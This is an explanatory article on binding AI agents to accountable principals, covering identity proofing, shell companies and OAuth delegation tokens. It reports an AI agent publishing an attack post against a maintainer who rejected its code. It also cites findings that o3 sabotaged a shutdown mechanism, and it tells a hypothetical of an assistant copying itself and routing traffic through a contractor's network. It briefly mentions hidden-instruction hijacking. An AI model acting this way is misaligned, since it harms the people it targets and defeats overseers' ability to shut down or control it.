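# Binding AI agents to accountable people and companies

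## What it means to bind an agent to a principal

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on outside services, people or other agents. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket, while a chatbot can only name the cheapest flight. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write that agents also differ from ordinary software because they can work from vague instructions and fill in the rest themselves. An agent is not a legal person, so no court can fine it or make it pay damages, and the remedy for any harm it causes has to come from a person or a company. Identity binding links an agent, or a particular action it takes, to a person or company that can be held accountable for it. The party an agent acts for is called its principal, a term from the law of agency.

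A case from February 2026 shows what can happen when nothing publicly links an agent to its principal. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) judged the contribution clearly AI-generated and the account an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh called it an agent "of unknown ownership". The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on GitHub and that nobody had claimed responsibility. The account name, code and blog post were all public, but none of them identified a person. The operator later chose to come forward,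 as Shambaugh reported in a Shamblog post titled "The Operator Came Forward".

### A florist's agent and its copies

Suppose a florist tells an agent to buy wedding flowers from wholesalers by Friday, spending up to 500 euros. The florist is the principal. A software company runs the agent on its own servers, so the company is the operator. If the florist ran the agent on the shop's own computer, the florist would be both principal and operator. A wholesaler that receives an order is the verifier, because it has to decide whether to trust the order.

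The software company offers the same agent to thousands of other shops. The florist uses one agent instance, a running copy with its own user, memory and tools. That instance may start sub-agents, perhaps one for each wholesaler, which disappear once they have collected the prices.

Suppose a wholesaler ships 900 euros' worth of lilies to an address given by "the florist's purchasing agent" and is not paid. The wholesaler cannot tell what went wrong. The agent may have misread its budget, or two sub-agents may each have placed an order without a record of the other's. A hidden instruction on a web page may have hijacked the agent, or a fraudster may have started a new copy of the same software and typed in the florist's name.

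With people, the question "who did it?" usually ends at a body. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that passports and fingerprint checks assume a single living person who persists through time. An agent has no body and, by default, no memory that lasts from one session to the next. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can run them as many instances at once, and Otsuka and colleagues see no way to keep an instance unique without tying it to particular hardware. They separate four things that people run together when they speak of an agent's identity:

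| Level | What it picks out | In the florist's case | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights and their design | The model behind every shop's agent | Until retraining |
| Agent | A configuration: instructions, persona, tools | The purchasing agent as set up for this shop | A session or a task |
| Workload | One running process | The copy that was running on Thursday at noon | Briefly |
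| Delegated | Authority that comes from a principal | Up to 500 euros, by Friday | As long as the grant |

Only the bottom row leads to somebody a court can reach.

Even what counts as a single instance is partly a matter of convention. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats one continuous chat session as an instance, but counts a new instance whenever the user asks the system to regenerate a response. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a long-running agent that receives new weights, then new instructions, then a new conversation. The paper finds no settled answer to when a different agent has replaced the original, and outside observers can seldom look inside a model to find one.

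According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a design for a national agent-identity layer in China, responsibility is harder to pin down for agents than for traditional software because agents are cheap to create, act semi-autonomously and cross organisational boundaries. Arbel and colleagues say that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a corporate one. A bad reputation attached only to an instance therefore has little effect, because the owner can delete that instance and start another.

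### Signatures, credentials and what they prove

Binding relies on digital signatures. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one given to others. To sign a message, the signer uses the private key to compute a number from it, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the message. It should be infeasible to produce a signature that passes this check without the private key, and if somebody changes "500 euros" to "5000 euros" after signing, the check fails. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but not who the holder is. To establish that, the wholesaler needs a credential, which is a digitally signed statement from a party it already trusts, such as a business register's confirmation that a certain public key belongs to the florist's shop. A delegation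 credential records which agent may do what, for which principal, and until when.

Authentication, authorisation and attribution are separate questions. Authentication establishes whether the agent is really the florist's. Authorisation establishes what the agent may do. The wholesaler may be certain that it is dealing with the florist's agent and still have to refuse an order for 900 euros because the agent isn't authorised to place it. Attribution comes afterwards, when somebody traces an order to the agent that placed it and from that agent to the florist. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authentication and authorisation in much the same way. It adds auditability, meaning that all parties can check that nobody has altered the claims and credentials, which is necessary for attributing an order weeks later.

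NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, describes people giving agents their own passwords as a common pattern. If the florist does this, the wholesaler's log records the order as the florist's, with no sign that an agent was involved. NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier and credentials and binding these to the user or system operating it. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that work for whoever holds them.

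### The definition, and the licence plate

Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper on infrastructure defines identity binding as authenticating an identity and linking it to an agent, an instance of an agent, or an agent's actions. If a florist uses an agent, authentication means checking that the florist exists and is the person applying. Linking might consist of the florist signing a statement that names the agent's public key.

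Either part can fail while the other works. A careful passport check doesn't help if three people then share one login for their agents, and a flawless cryptographic link doesn't identify anyone if it leads to an account in an invented name. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a person passes the identity check once, and then only has to link each new agent by registering its public key and accepting a credential that records the link. Sub-agents that reach their tools through the same server as the parent agent inherit its link.

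The definition doesn't specify whether the link attaches to the agent or to its actions. If it attaches to the agent instance, everything that instance does can be traced to the florist. Linking actions instead means each order carries its own proof of the link, which remains useful after the instance is gone. Chan and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to link single mouse clicks and ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions, which for the wholesaler would naturally mean whole orders.

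Their analogy is the licence plate. A car cannot pay for the damage it does, but its plate and a registry connect it to a driver. Passers-by see the plate but not the driver's name, and Chan and colleagues likewise stress that linking an identity to an agent does not mean publishing it. The link might be open only to authorised parties, for example for legal action, or might disclose only that some real person is responsible. The florist can be bound to the agent without the wholesaler learning the florist's name. The analogy is weaker on copying, because a plate is bolted to one car, but an operator can duplicate an agent together with any secret key stored in its files, and both copies will produce valid signatures.

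Binding does not settle who is to blame, either. If the florist's shop belonged to a chain, the employee who gave the instruction, the manager who reviewed the agent's purchases and the chain itself might each bear part of the responsibility. Chan and colleagues also allow for links to people other than the user, such as an overseer or an insurer that has agreed to cover losses. But binding does give a court a place to start. For instance, it could serve as evidence that the agent entered a contract for the florist.

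Accounts already bind some agents to people or companies. Banks have to verify who their customers are, so an agent that pays through a florist's bank account can be traced to the florist. Many other services have only a pseudonym and an email address. In 2025, Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for dealings between agents. This gap allows Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many to swamp a vote or a market. Agents can supply the extra participants almost free.

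### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and brings in cheap open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one agent that appears to have authorised the connection.

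Finding the human who should answer for an AI's act requires what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, a tie between every action of an AI and some human principal. To establish which AI actor did it, investigators would need "thick" identity, a way of sorting models, copies and sub-agents into separate, lasting units, each with coherent goals of its own.

Identity binding supplies thin identity. This makes copying much less of a problem, because thin identity does not require anyone to decide how many agents there are. If every sub-agent carries a link to the florist, the wholesaler can send the bill without knowing which of them ordered the lilies. Copying is harder to handle when agents of different principals work on one task, as they do in the story, because somebody then has to tell the agents apart well enough to avoid attributing one agent's act to another's principal. People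 also have reasons to make agents hard to trace. Arbel and colleagues observe that even a careful user who means no harm would prefer this, other things being equal, since any use of an agent carries some risk of liability.

They do not think thin identity is enough. A principal may be dead, abroad or penniless. Even a solvent and careful one cannot foresee or watch every decision an agent makes, and watching them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They compare relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could punish an employer for an employee's violent crime but never the employee. They propose sanctioning the AI as well, by taking away money or computing power that it needs for its goals. This works only if the sanction falls on the AI that misbehaved. If Anna takes the blame whenever her twin Betty misbehaves, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason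 to stop. They intend their remedy, a company run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans, to provide both kinds of identity.

Other legal scholars see no need for the thick kind. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote as an opponent, holds that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. The dispute depends largely on whether penalties influence AI agents reliably enough for law to use them. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described the computer as holding the only copy of them. This is some evidence that what counts as "the same agent" affects how models behave, but much weaker evidence that a fine would deter one. On either view, a link to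 the florist is useful to the wholesaler who is owed for the lilies.

### Where the idea came from

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system an ID. It would contain a unique identifier and any information that might help those who deal with the instance, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance and incident records. An instance that started others would be their "ancestor", and linked IDs would let an investigator trace a harmful campaign back through these ancestors. Existing tools could not do this, because a user account lumps together everything that one user's systems do, and an API token does not identify its holder across different services. Including the user's identity was optional, and perhaps suitable only where the stakes were high. Chan and colleagues called for limited experiments and wanted services to remain open to instances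 without IDs.

In January 2025 South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, under which an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the task requires. The infrastructure paper of the same year then treated identity binding as a separate component from agent IDs and from certificates about how an agent behaves. In November 2025 Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that investigators need to determine which system caused a harm and under whose authority it acted. They thought it too early to tell whether the proposed frameworks would work at scale.

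Governments took up this question in 2026. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked on behalf of NIST, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to bind an agent's actions to human authorisation. Their project starts with agents inside enterprises and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The florist's agent would look like one of these to a wholesaler dealing with it for the first time. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, was still inviting comments in November. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.

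Singapore convened scientists, AI developers and government institutes in May 2026, and the consensus published that July came with ten principles for managing agents. One of them, "traceable identity", is that each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. These are meant to help people check whom they are dealing with, trace an agent's acts afterwards, and step in when it malfunctions. The principle leaves organisations to decide what should happen to an agent's credentials if it keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it, as the florist's agent was still doing on Saturday.

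The identification of AI agents again came up often at the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, found little new in the discussion, since standards groups have worked on authentication, delegation and privacy for decades and agents mostly add speed and scale. She asked why anyone wants to identify agents, and what identifying them means for the people they act for.

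## Verifying the person or company behind the agent

Before anyone can bind an agent to the florist, someone has to check that the florist exists and that the applicant is the florist, a step called identity proofing. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current US federal standard, define it as establishing, to some degree of assurance, a relationship between someone using an online service and a real-life person. When the principal is a company, the check also has to show that the applicant is authorized to act for it.

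### From a passport to a credential

Suppose the florist applies from home with a passport and a phone. The identity provider, the organisation that runs the check, first has to work out which person the florist claims to be. It collects the passport and a few facts, normally a name, a date of birth, an address and a government identifier such as the passport number. Hundreds of people may share the name, but the combination should fit only one. NIST calls this step resolution.

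The provider then validates the passport by checking that it is genuine, accurate and in date. Modern passports contain a chip, and the provider checks the issuing state's signature on the chip's data. It also compares the florist's details with records held by an authoritative source, such as the agency that issued the passport, or by a regulated data company whose records trace back to such a source.

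A thief can hold a genuine passport, so the provider still has to match the applicant to the evidence, which NIST calls verification. Software or an employee may compare the florist's face with the passport photo. For some kinds of evidence, the provider can instead send a code to an address it has confirmed, pay a tiny sum into a bank account and ask how much arrived, or have the florist log in to an existing account. NIST bans security questions for this purpose. Online face checks need extra protection because an attacker can hold a photo up to the camera or feed a deepfake video directly into the software.

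If everything matches, the provider opens an account for the florist, records which evidence and methods it used, and attaches a login method, such as a passkey on the florist's phone. It also sends a notice to a confirmed address, which gives the real owner of a stolen passport a chance to find out that someone has used it. The provider can now issue a credential stating that a certain public key belongs to somebody who has passed the check. Unless the provider later asks to check the florist's face again, anyone who has the phone and can unlock it can pass for the florist.

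NIST grades the whole process by identity assurance level (IAL). The level depends partly on the evidence, which NIST rates as fair (a bank or phone account), strong (a physical driving licence) or superior (an electronic passport, a mobile driving licence or the EU's digital identity wallet).

| Level | Minimum evidence | Setting | Attacks it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One fair item | Online or in person | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities, leaked personal data |
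| IAL2 | One superior item, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | Online or in person, with stricter matching | Basic forgery, stolen documents, simple deception |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | On site, with trained staff present or on a video link; the provider keeps a biometric sample | Advanced forgery and theft, and later denials by the applicant |

### What different starting points prove

An agent's identity has to start from a record that the verifier already trusts. These records, or roots, differ widely in what they prove.

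| Root | What it establishes | What it leaves open | NIST level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email or platform account | Somebody controls the account | Who that is | None |
| Payment card | A bank or card company issued the card | Whether the applicant is the cardholder | None by itself; a confirmed bank account can support IAL1 |
| Document and face check | A real person with a matching document took part | Whether that person will control the agent | IAL2, or IAL3 on site with staff |
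| Government digital identity | The state has identified the holder, and somebody unlocked the holder's device | Whether the holder will control the agent | IAL2 |
| Company register entry | The company exists | Whether the applicant may act for it, and often who owns it | Outside the scale |
| vLEI with a role credential | The company exists and a named person holds a certain position in it | Who ultimately owns the company | Outside the scale |

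A card number typed into a web form shows only that somebody knows the number. A bank account is better evidence, because banks have to identify their customers and the applicant can prove access by reporting the amount of a small deposit. To meet IAL1, the provider would still have to obtain a government identifier and check the applicant's details against reliable records.

To use a government digital identity, the florist unlocks a wallet on their phone with a PIN or fingerprint. The wallet then presents signed facts, so the florist doesn't have to send a photograph of a passport. Otsuka and colleagues note that the EU designed its wallet for citizens rather than agents. The wallet can establish who the florist is, but somebody still has to link the agent to the florist.

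NIST's levels apply only to people, because the guidelines exclude organisations. For companies, the Chinese system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* uses the state market regulator's registration data instead of the police ministry's identity service. But company details are largely public, so a fraudster can copy a reputable company's name and number from the register and submit details that are correct.

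The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier, or vLEI, deals with this problem by connecting named people to a company. An ordinary LEI is a 20-character code that identifies a company, mainly in financial markets. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the codes and authorises organisations to issue the verifiable version, a signed credential containing the company's LEI. Role credentials then link people to the company through official positions, such as chief executive or finance director, or through functions the company defines for itself, such as purchasing flowers. GLEIF requires issuers to verify the identities of the company's representatives to at least NIST's IAL2.

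Suppose the chain's purchasing manager signs an instruction to an agent. The wholesaler can check that the manager works for the chain without phoning anyone, by following the signatures from the manager to the chain, from the chain to the issuer and from the issuer to GLEIF. But the wholesaler won't learn who owns the chain, because LEI records can name a parent company that includes the chain in its accounts but not the people who ultimately own that parent.

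### One check, many agents

Identity proofing requires a document, a face and sometimes a member of staff, while linking an agent requires only a new key and a new signature. If proofing takes five minutes and linking takes ten seconds, a principal with a thousand agents would need about 86 hours to do both for every agent, but just under three hours if one proofing covered them all. It therefore makes sense to verify a person once and link agents afterwards, as the Chinese system does. In that system, linking is also how the principal knowingly accepts responsibility for an agent, and someone who never links an agent doesn't have to answer for it.

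A single check cannot show that the same person is still in charge when later agents are added. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that a straw principal, someone who lends or sells an identity to hide who controls an agent, has to pass only once to bind any number of agents. The first face check is therefore the only protection against straw principals.

Repeating the identity check for every agent would not stop a willing straw person, but whoever recruited them would have to bring them back each time, and probably pay them again. It would help more against a thief who has stolen the florist's phone and PIN. If the florist is checked only once, the thief can keep linking agents until somebody notices, but a check for every agent would also require the florist's face. Information from a single check also goes out of date, because a director may have resigned since then or the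 florist may have sold the shop.

Some options fall in between. At IAL3, the provider keeps a biometric sample from the applicant and must compare the applicant with it when handing over the login device in a later session. A provider could make a similar comparison whenever a principal links an unusual number of agents or wants one of them to spend large sums. The florist with a single purchasing agent would rarely face a second check. NIST also requires providers that allow one person several accounts to track which accounts belong to the same person and check them for fraud. A provider could count each person's agents in the same way.

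### Invented, stolen and borrowed identities

One of the seven threats to identity proofing that NIST lists is the synthetic identity, in which an attacker fabricates evidence of a person who doesn't exist, for instance by opening a credit card under a false name to build up a credit history. If an agent's credential rests on such an identity, tracing it won't lead to a real person. Synthetic identities are much harder to use when the applicant's details are checked against official records and their face is compared with a genuine document, so credentials rooted only in accounts are the most exposed.

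When the identity is stolen, tracing the agent leads to the victim of the theft. The wholesaler bills the victim for 900 euros' worth of lilies, and the victim then has to prove that the agent belonged to someone else. Face checks are the main defence, but an attacker can sometimes get the victim to complete the check. NIST gives the example of a job applicant who sends identity documents to a fake employer. If the fake employer also persuades the applicant to do a "routine" face scan, the passport and the face are both genuine, even though the applicant has been misled about the purpose of the scan.

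People can avoid an identity check by buying an account from someone who has already passed it. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, every system of real-name registration has produced a black market in verified accounts, and the paper assumes that China's agent system will too. It cites only two earlier studies, which is thin support for a claim about every system. The claim is still plausible, because verified accounts are valuable to people who want to stay hidden, and owners lose very little by selling them until something goes wrong.

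NIST's list has no entry for a person who knowingly takes the identity check on someone else's behalf. NIST does require staff at attended sessions to learn the signs of coercion and manipulation. This may help if somebody has threatened the applicant, but a person who does it for the money has no reason to look distressed.

Suppose a fraudster pays a student 200 euros to pass the check and hand over the phone. The fraudster links fifty purchasing agents, and every credential that reaches the wholesaler is valid. When the wholesaler complains, tracing works as designed and leads to the student, who has no savings and knows the fraudster only by a nickname. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes such a principal as definite but not necessarily responsible. Finding the fraudster takes ordinary detective work, such as questioning the student and following the 200 euros.

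### Companies with hidden owners

A shell company, like the student, can stand in for the person behind an agent. It has a legal identity, so it can hold a bank account, own property and go to court, but it has little or no business of its own. Setting one up takes hours or days and costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Most shell companies are legal and harmless, such as those that exist to hold shares in other companies. They become a problem when nobody can find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) quotes a seller who advertised a corporation as "A person you control… yet cannot be held accountable for its actions".

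In December 2009 a search of a plane in Bangkok turned up North Korean weapons on their way to Iran. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, recounts that a New Zealand shell company had leased the plane. New Zealand law required the company to name only one director, who could be a nominee filling the post for someone else. The company was real, but its registration did not help identify the people behind the deal, who were still unknown when the book was published.

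International rules are supposed to prevent this. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to make sure their authorities can find out who owns and controls a company. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards. In practice, the work of identifying owners often falls to corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman wanted to know whether these firms asked customers for identification.

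Researchers compiled a list of 3,773 company formation providers by searching Google for terms such as "company formation" in every country. They then posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to providers in 182 countries. Each email asked the provider to set up a company, gave common reasons such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. Most providers received two emails, at least three months apart to make them less likely to notice the experiment.

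The team chose at random which email each provider received, as in a drug trial. Some emails came from harmless-looking customers and served as the placebo. Others hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules and the penalties for breaking them, or offered the provider extra money to ignore the rules. Any difference in the replies would then reflect the wording rather than the kind of provider that received it.

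Providers did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any. One provider, replying to an email written to suggest terrorist financing, offered to form a company anonymously "for an extra $25". Reminding providers of the rules made no difference, even when the reminder mentioned penalties, but offering them extra money sharply reduced the share that asked for certified documents. Customers who looked like corrupt officials received fewer replies than the placebo customers, but the providers that did reply were less likely to demand certified documents from them.

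Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in OECD countries such as the United States and Britain. *Anonymous shell companies*, a later article from the same project by Allred, Findley and colleagues, covered 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found lower compliance in the OECD.

The percentages are based only on replies, and many providers never answered, a few perhaps because they were suspicious. Providers refused harmless and risky customers at similar rates, so the researchers thought deliberate screening explained only a small minority of cases. The experiment also measured offers rather than finished sales, so some providers may have asked for a passport later. Even with generous allowances for both limitations, a customer who kept emailing providers could expect to find one willing to sell an anonymous company.

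Governments tightened the rules during the following decade, and the team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 6,000 providers and 5,400 approaches. A preliminary comparison in the 2022 paper by Findley and colleagues showed no apparent improvement, and compliance may even have fallen. This fits a complaint, quoted in the paper, by the then president of the Financial Action Task Force that firms and supervisors focus on filling in forms correctly and neglect the real risks.

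Still, some evidence suggests that checking customers can work. Several countries that regulate corporate service providers had almost perfect records in the first experiment, and the better record of tax havens is consistent with the stricter laws that other countries had pressed them to adopt. Whether the checks work seems to depend on whether anyone supervises the firms that do them.

Identity providers for agents would face much the same temptation as the firms in the experiment, because they earn money from each applicant they accept and somebody else usually bears the loss if they accept the wrong one. NIST already requires them to record what evidence they saw and how they checked it, so an auditor could review a sample of those records. The auditor could also send in false applicants, as Findley and his colleagues did.

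### Ownership reporting in the United States

The United States tried to close the gap by collecting owners' names itself. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and a reporting rule that took effect in 2024 required about 32 million companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, who their beneficial owners were. Court injunctions interrupted the scheme, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every domestic company. According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, about 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, fewer than one in a thousand of the original number.

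The exemption became permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. The U.S. Treasury also announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that it would delete the information it already held about US persons. It argued that the reporting requirement burdened millions of law-abiding small businesses and that ending it would not harm national security.

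On 5 October the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act itself, Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reported. The Act therefore stands, but the Treasury has exempted nearly all the companies it once covered. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the exemption, which they regard as a repeal by regulation, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026).

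Banks still have to ask certain questions about ownership when a company opens an account, as Bisanz and colleagues point out, though FinCEN has to revise that rule too. For now, the bank that handles an agent's payments should know something about the company's owners. If the agent makes no payments, investigators may find only a properly registered company with no owner on file with the federal government.

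Some proposals rely on companies to make agents accountable. Arbel and colleagues, for example, propose AI-run companies that would need identifiable human owners. They compare linking an AI's actions to a human principal with banks' know-your-customer rules, and also cite the US law on ownership reporting. A government that adopted their idea would have to collect the kind of information that the Treasury has decided to delete.

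Identity proofing can establish that an agent's principal is a specific legal person, but not that this person controls the agent. The student with the borrowed phone and the nominee director in New Zealand were both easy to identify. A court can start with them, but it still has to find out who was giving the orders.

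## How a principal delegates authority to an agent

Once an identity provider has checked who the florist is, the florist still has to tell wholesalers which agent may buy flowers, and on what terms. The florist can't do this by typing limits into the agent's instructions, because the wholesalers never see them. South and colleagues describe an imaginary diagnostic agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the full patient records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the login had included the agent's limits, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

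### Three tokens

South and colleagues base their proposal for authenticated delegation on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two systems that many websites already use. OAuth lets a person give one service access to part of their account at another, as when an online calendar reads flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect adds logins, in which an OpenID Provider, such as Google or Facebook, confirms a user's identity to other services. Both rely on tokens, short records that one service issues and another accepts as evidence.

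The florist's agent needs three tokens, in this order:

1. The florist logs in to an OpenID Provider, which signs a user ID token. It contains information about the florist and is the same kind of token that people use in everyday logins.
2. The florist registers the agent with the provider and obtains an agent-ID token. This contains a unique identifier and perhaps the agent's capabilities, known limitations and relations to other AI systems. A software company could register the agent in the background when the florist first starts it.
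3. The florist signs a delegation token, which authorises the agent to act within certain limits and refers to both of the other tokens.

The reference can be a hash, a short value that a computer calculates from a text. Any change to the text produces a different hash, so the wholesaler would notice if anyone transferred the florist's permission to another agent or customer.

When an order arrives, the wholesaler checks the florist's signature on the delegation token. It then checks that the hashes match the two ID tokens, that a provider it trusts vouches for both, and that the delegation has not expired or been cancelled. Finally, it compares the order with the limits. The wholesaler also needs proof that the order comes from the registered agent, because an attacker could copy genuine tokens and present them with a different AI system. The agent could provide this proof by signing its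 output together with its ID, but then even a harmless change to the output, such as a corrected typo, would invalidate the signature.

If the wholesaler uses a sales agent, both sides have to go through these checks. The sales agent asks the florist's provider to confirm the tokens. That provider only answers requesters it can identify, so the sales agent presents its own agent-ID token, which the florist's provider confirms with the wholesaler's provider. The purchasing agent then checks the sales agent's tokens with the wholesaler's provider in the same way.

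South and colleagues want the florist to sign the delegation token personally, as evidence that the florist knowingly granted these powers. In an appendix, they also suggest that the OpenID Provider could issue it. This would be more convenient, but in a dispute the wholesaler would have only the provider's record that the florist agreed. South and colleagues report no tests of the framework, so they give no figures for how long these checks take or how often they fail.

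### The florist's token, field by field

South and colleagues leave the exact format open. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, includes a sample token for an email assistant. It names the user, the agent, the model and the purpose, and it expires after 24 hours. The assistant may read and draft emails and view the calendar, but sending emails isn't on the list. A delegation token for the florist's agent could look like this:

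| Field | Florist's entry | What the wholesaler does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Token number | 4471 | Recognises a token it has seen before |
| Principal | The florist's shop, with the hash of the user ID token | Knows whom to bill |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 12, with the hash of the agent-ID token | Knows which agent has permission |
| Agent's public key | A long number | Checks that this agent signed the order |
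| Purpose | Flowers for a wedding | Points the agent to suitable products |
| Actions | Ask for prices, place orders | Refuses anything else, such as a change to the florist's account |
| Sellers | Wholesalers A, B and C | Checks that it is on the list |
| Goods | Lilies, roses and greenery, by product number | Compares them with the order |
| Spending limit | 500 euros in total, including delivery | Refuses any larger order |
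| Delivery address | The shop | Refuses to ship anywhere else |
| Sub-agents | Allowed, within the same limits | Accepts orders from them |
| Validity | Monday 9:00 to Friday 18:00 | Refuses earlier or later orders |
| Status address | A web address | Checks whether the florist has cancelled the token |
| Log address | A web address | Records the order there |
| Signature | The florist's, covering every field above | Checks that nobody has changed the token |

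The fraudster who typed in the florist's name and had 900 euros' worth of lilies sent elsewhere would fail several of these checks. Ordinary software can carry out nearly all of them, but the purpose is too vague for software to check. A single wholesaler also cannot enforce the total, because it doesn't know what the agent has bought from the other two.

### Logging in as the florist or for the florist

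If an agent simply uses the florist's own login, the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, calls this impersonation. The agent has all the rights that the token gives the florist. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both parties. The main part of such a token might read:

```
{
  "sub": "florist@shop.example",
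  "aud": "wholesaler-a.example",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-12" }
}
```

Here "sub" (subject) is the florist, "aud" (audience) is the only wholesaler that should accept the token, and "act" (actor) is the agent acting for the florist. Without the "act" line, the same token amounts to impersonation.

The agent requests the delegation token from the authorisation server, which issues OAuth tokens. It sends the server one token that represents the florist and another that represents the agent. If it sends only the florist's, the server cannot issue a delegation token. The florist's token can also include a "may_act" entry naming the agent that may act for the florist. The server can then refuse another agent that has obtained a copy of the florist's token.

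If agent 12 passes the job to a sub-agent, the new token names the sub-agent as the actor and nests agent 12 one level deeper as a previous actor. The wholesaler can read the whole history, but the standard forbids it to consider previous actors when deciding whether to grant access. So a wholesaler that has barred agent 12 over an unpaid bill would have to judge the sub-agent's order as if agent 12 had no part in it. The authorisation server signs the token as a whole, so the wholesaler has to trust the server's account of who delegated to whom.

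Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format contained a chain of delegation that others could verify cryptographically. In the same month, McGuinness (2026) pointed out that existing specifications describe actors inconsistently across token types, and drafted a common format in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. A wholesaler that deals with agents from several companies may therefore have to read the same kind of delegation statement in several formats.

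### Verifiable credentials as an alternative

With OpenID Connect, the florist may have to approve the agent separately at every wholesaler, much as people do when they connect a new email program to each of their accounts. South and colleagues note that the agent could skip these logins by presenting its delegation token directly, but the wholesaler would then be less sure that the token is still current. The OpenID Provider also takes part in every login, so it can record which wholesalers the agent visits and when.

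Verifiable credentials avoid this dependence on one provider. The florist signs a credential that lists the agent's permissions, the agent keeps it, and each wholesaler checks the signature for itself. The agent can also reveal only part of the credential, for example to prove that it may buy lilies without showing its other permissions.

The drawback of verifiable credentials is that developers have to build more themselves. OpenID Connect comes with well-tested software for renewing tokens, cancelling them and restricting them to one recipient. Doing the same with verifiable credentials on a large scale takes extra work, especially if every check requires a blockchain lookup. South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be most practical. An agent-ID token could contain a verifiable credential, so that wholesalers with ordinary login software could read the token and those with newer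 software could also check the credential.

Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, proposes keeping permissions out of verifiable credentials altogether. A credential would state facts about the florist, and a separate "delegation grant" would transfer authority to the agent. This suits the florist, whose business registration may last for years while the agent's permission ends on Friday. The verifier then computes

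Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → {true, false}

where C is the set of credentials, π the proof that the agent controls the right keys, Δ the chain of delegation grants, P the verifier's own policy and S up-to-date information about cancellations. The result is true only if every part is valid and the grants cover the action. Recording the grants on a blockchain is optional.

### A delegation for one purchase

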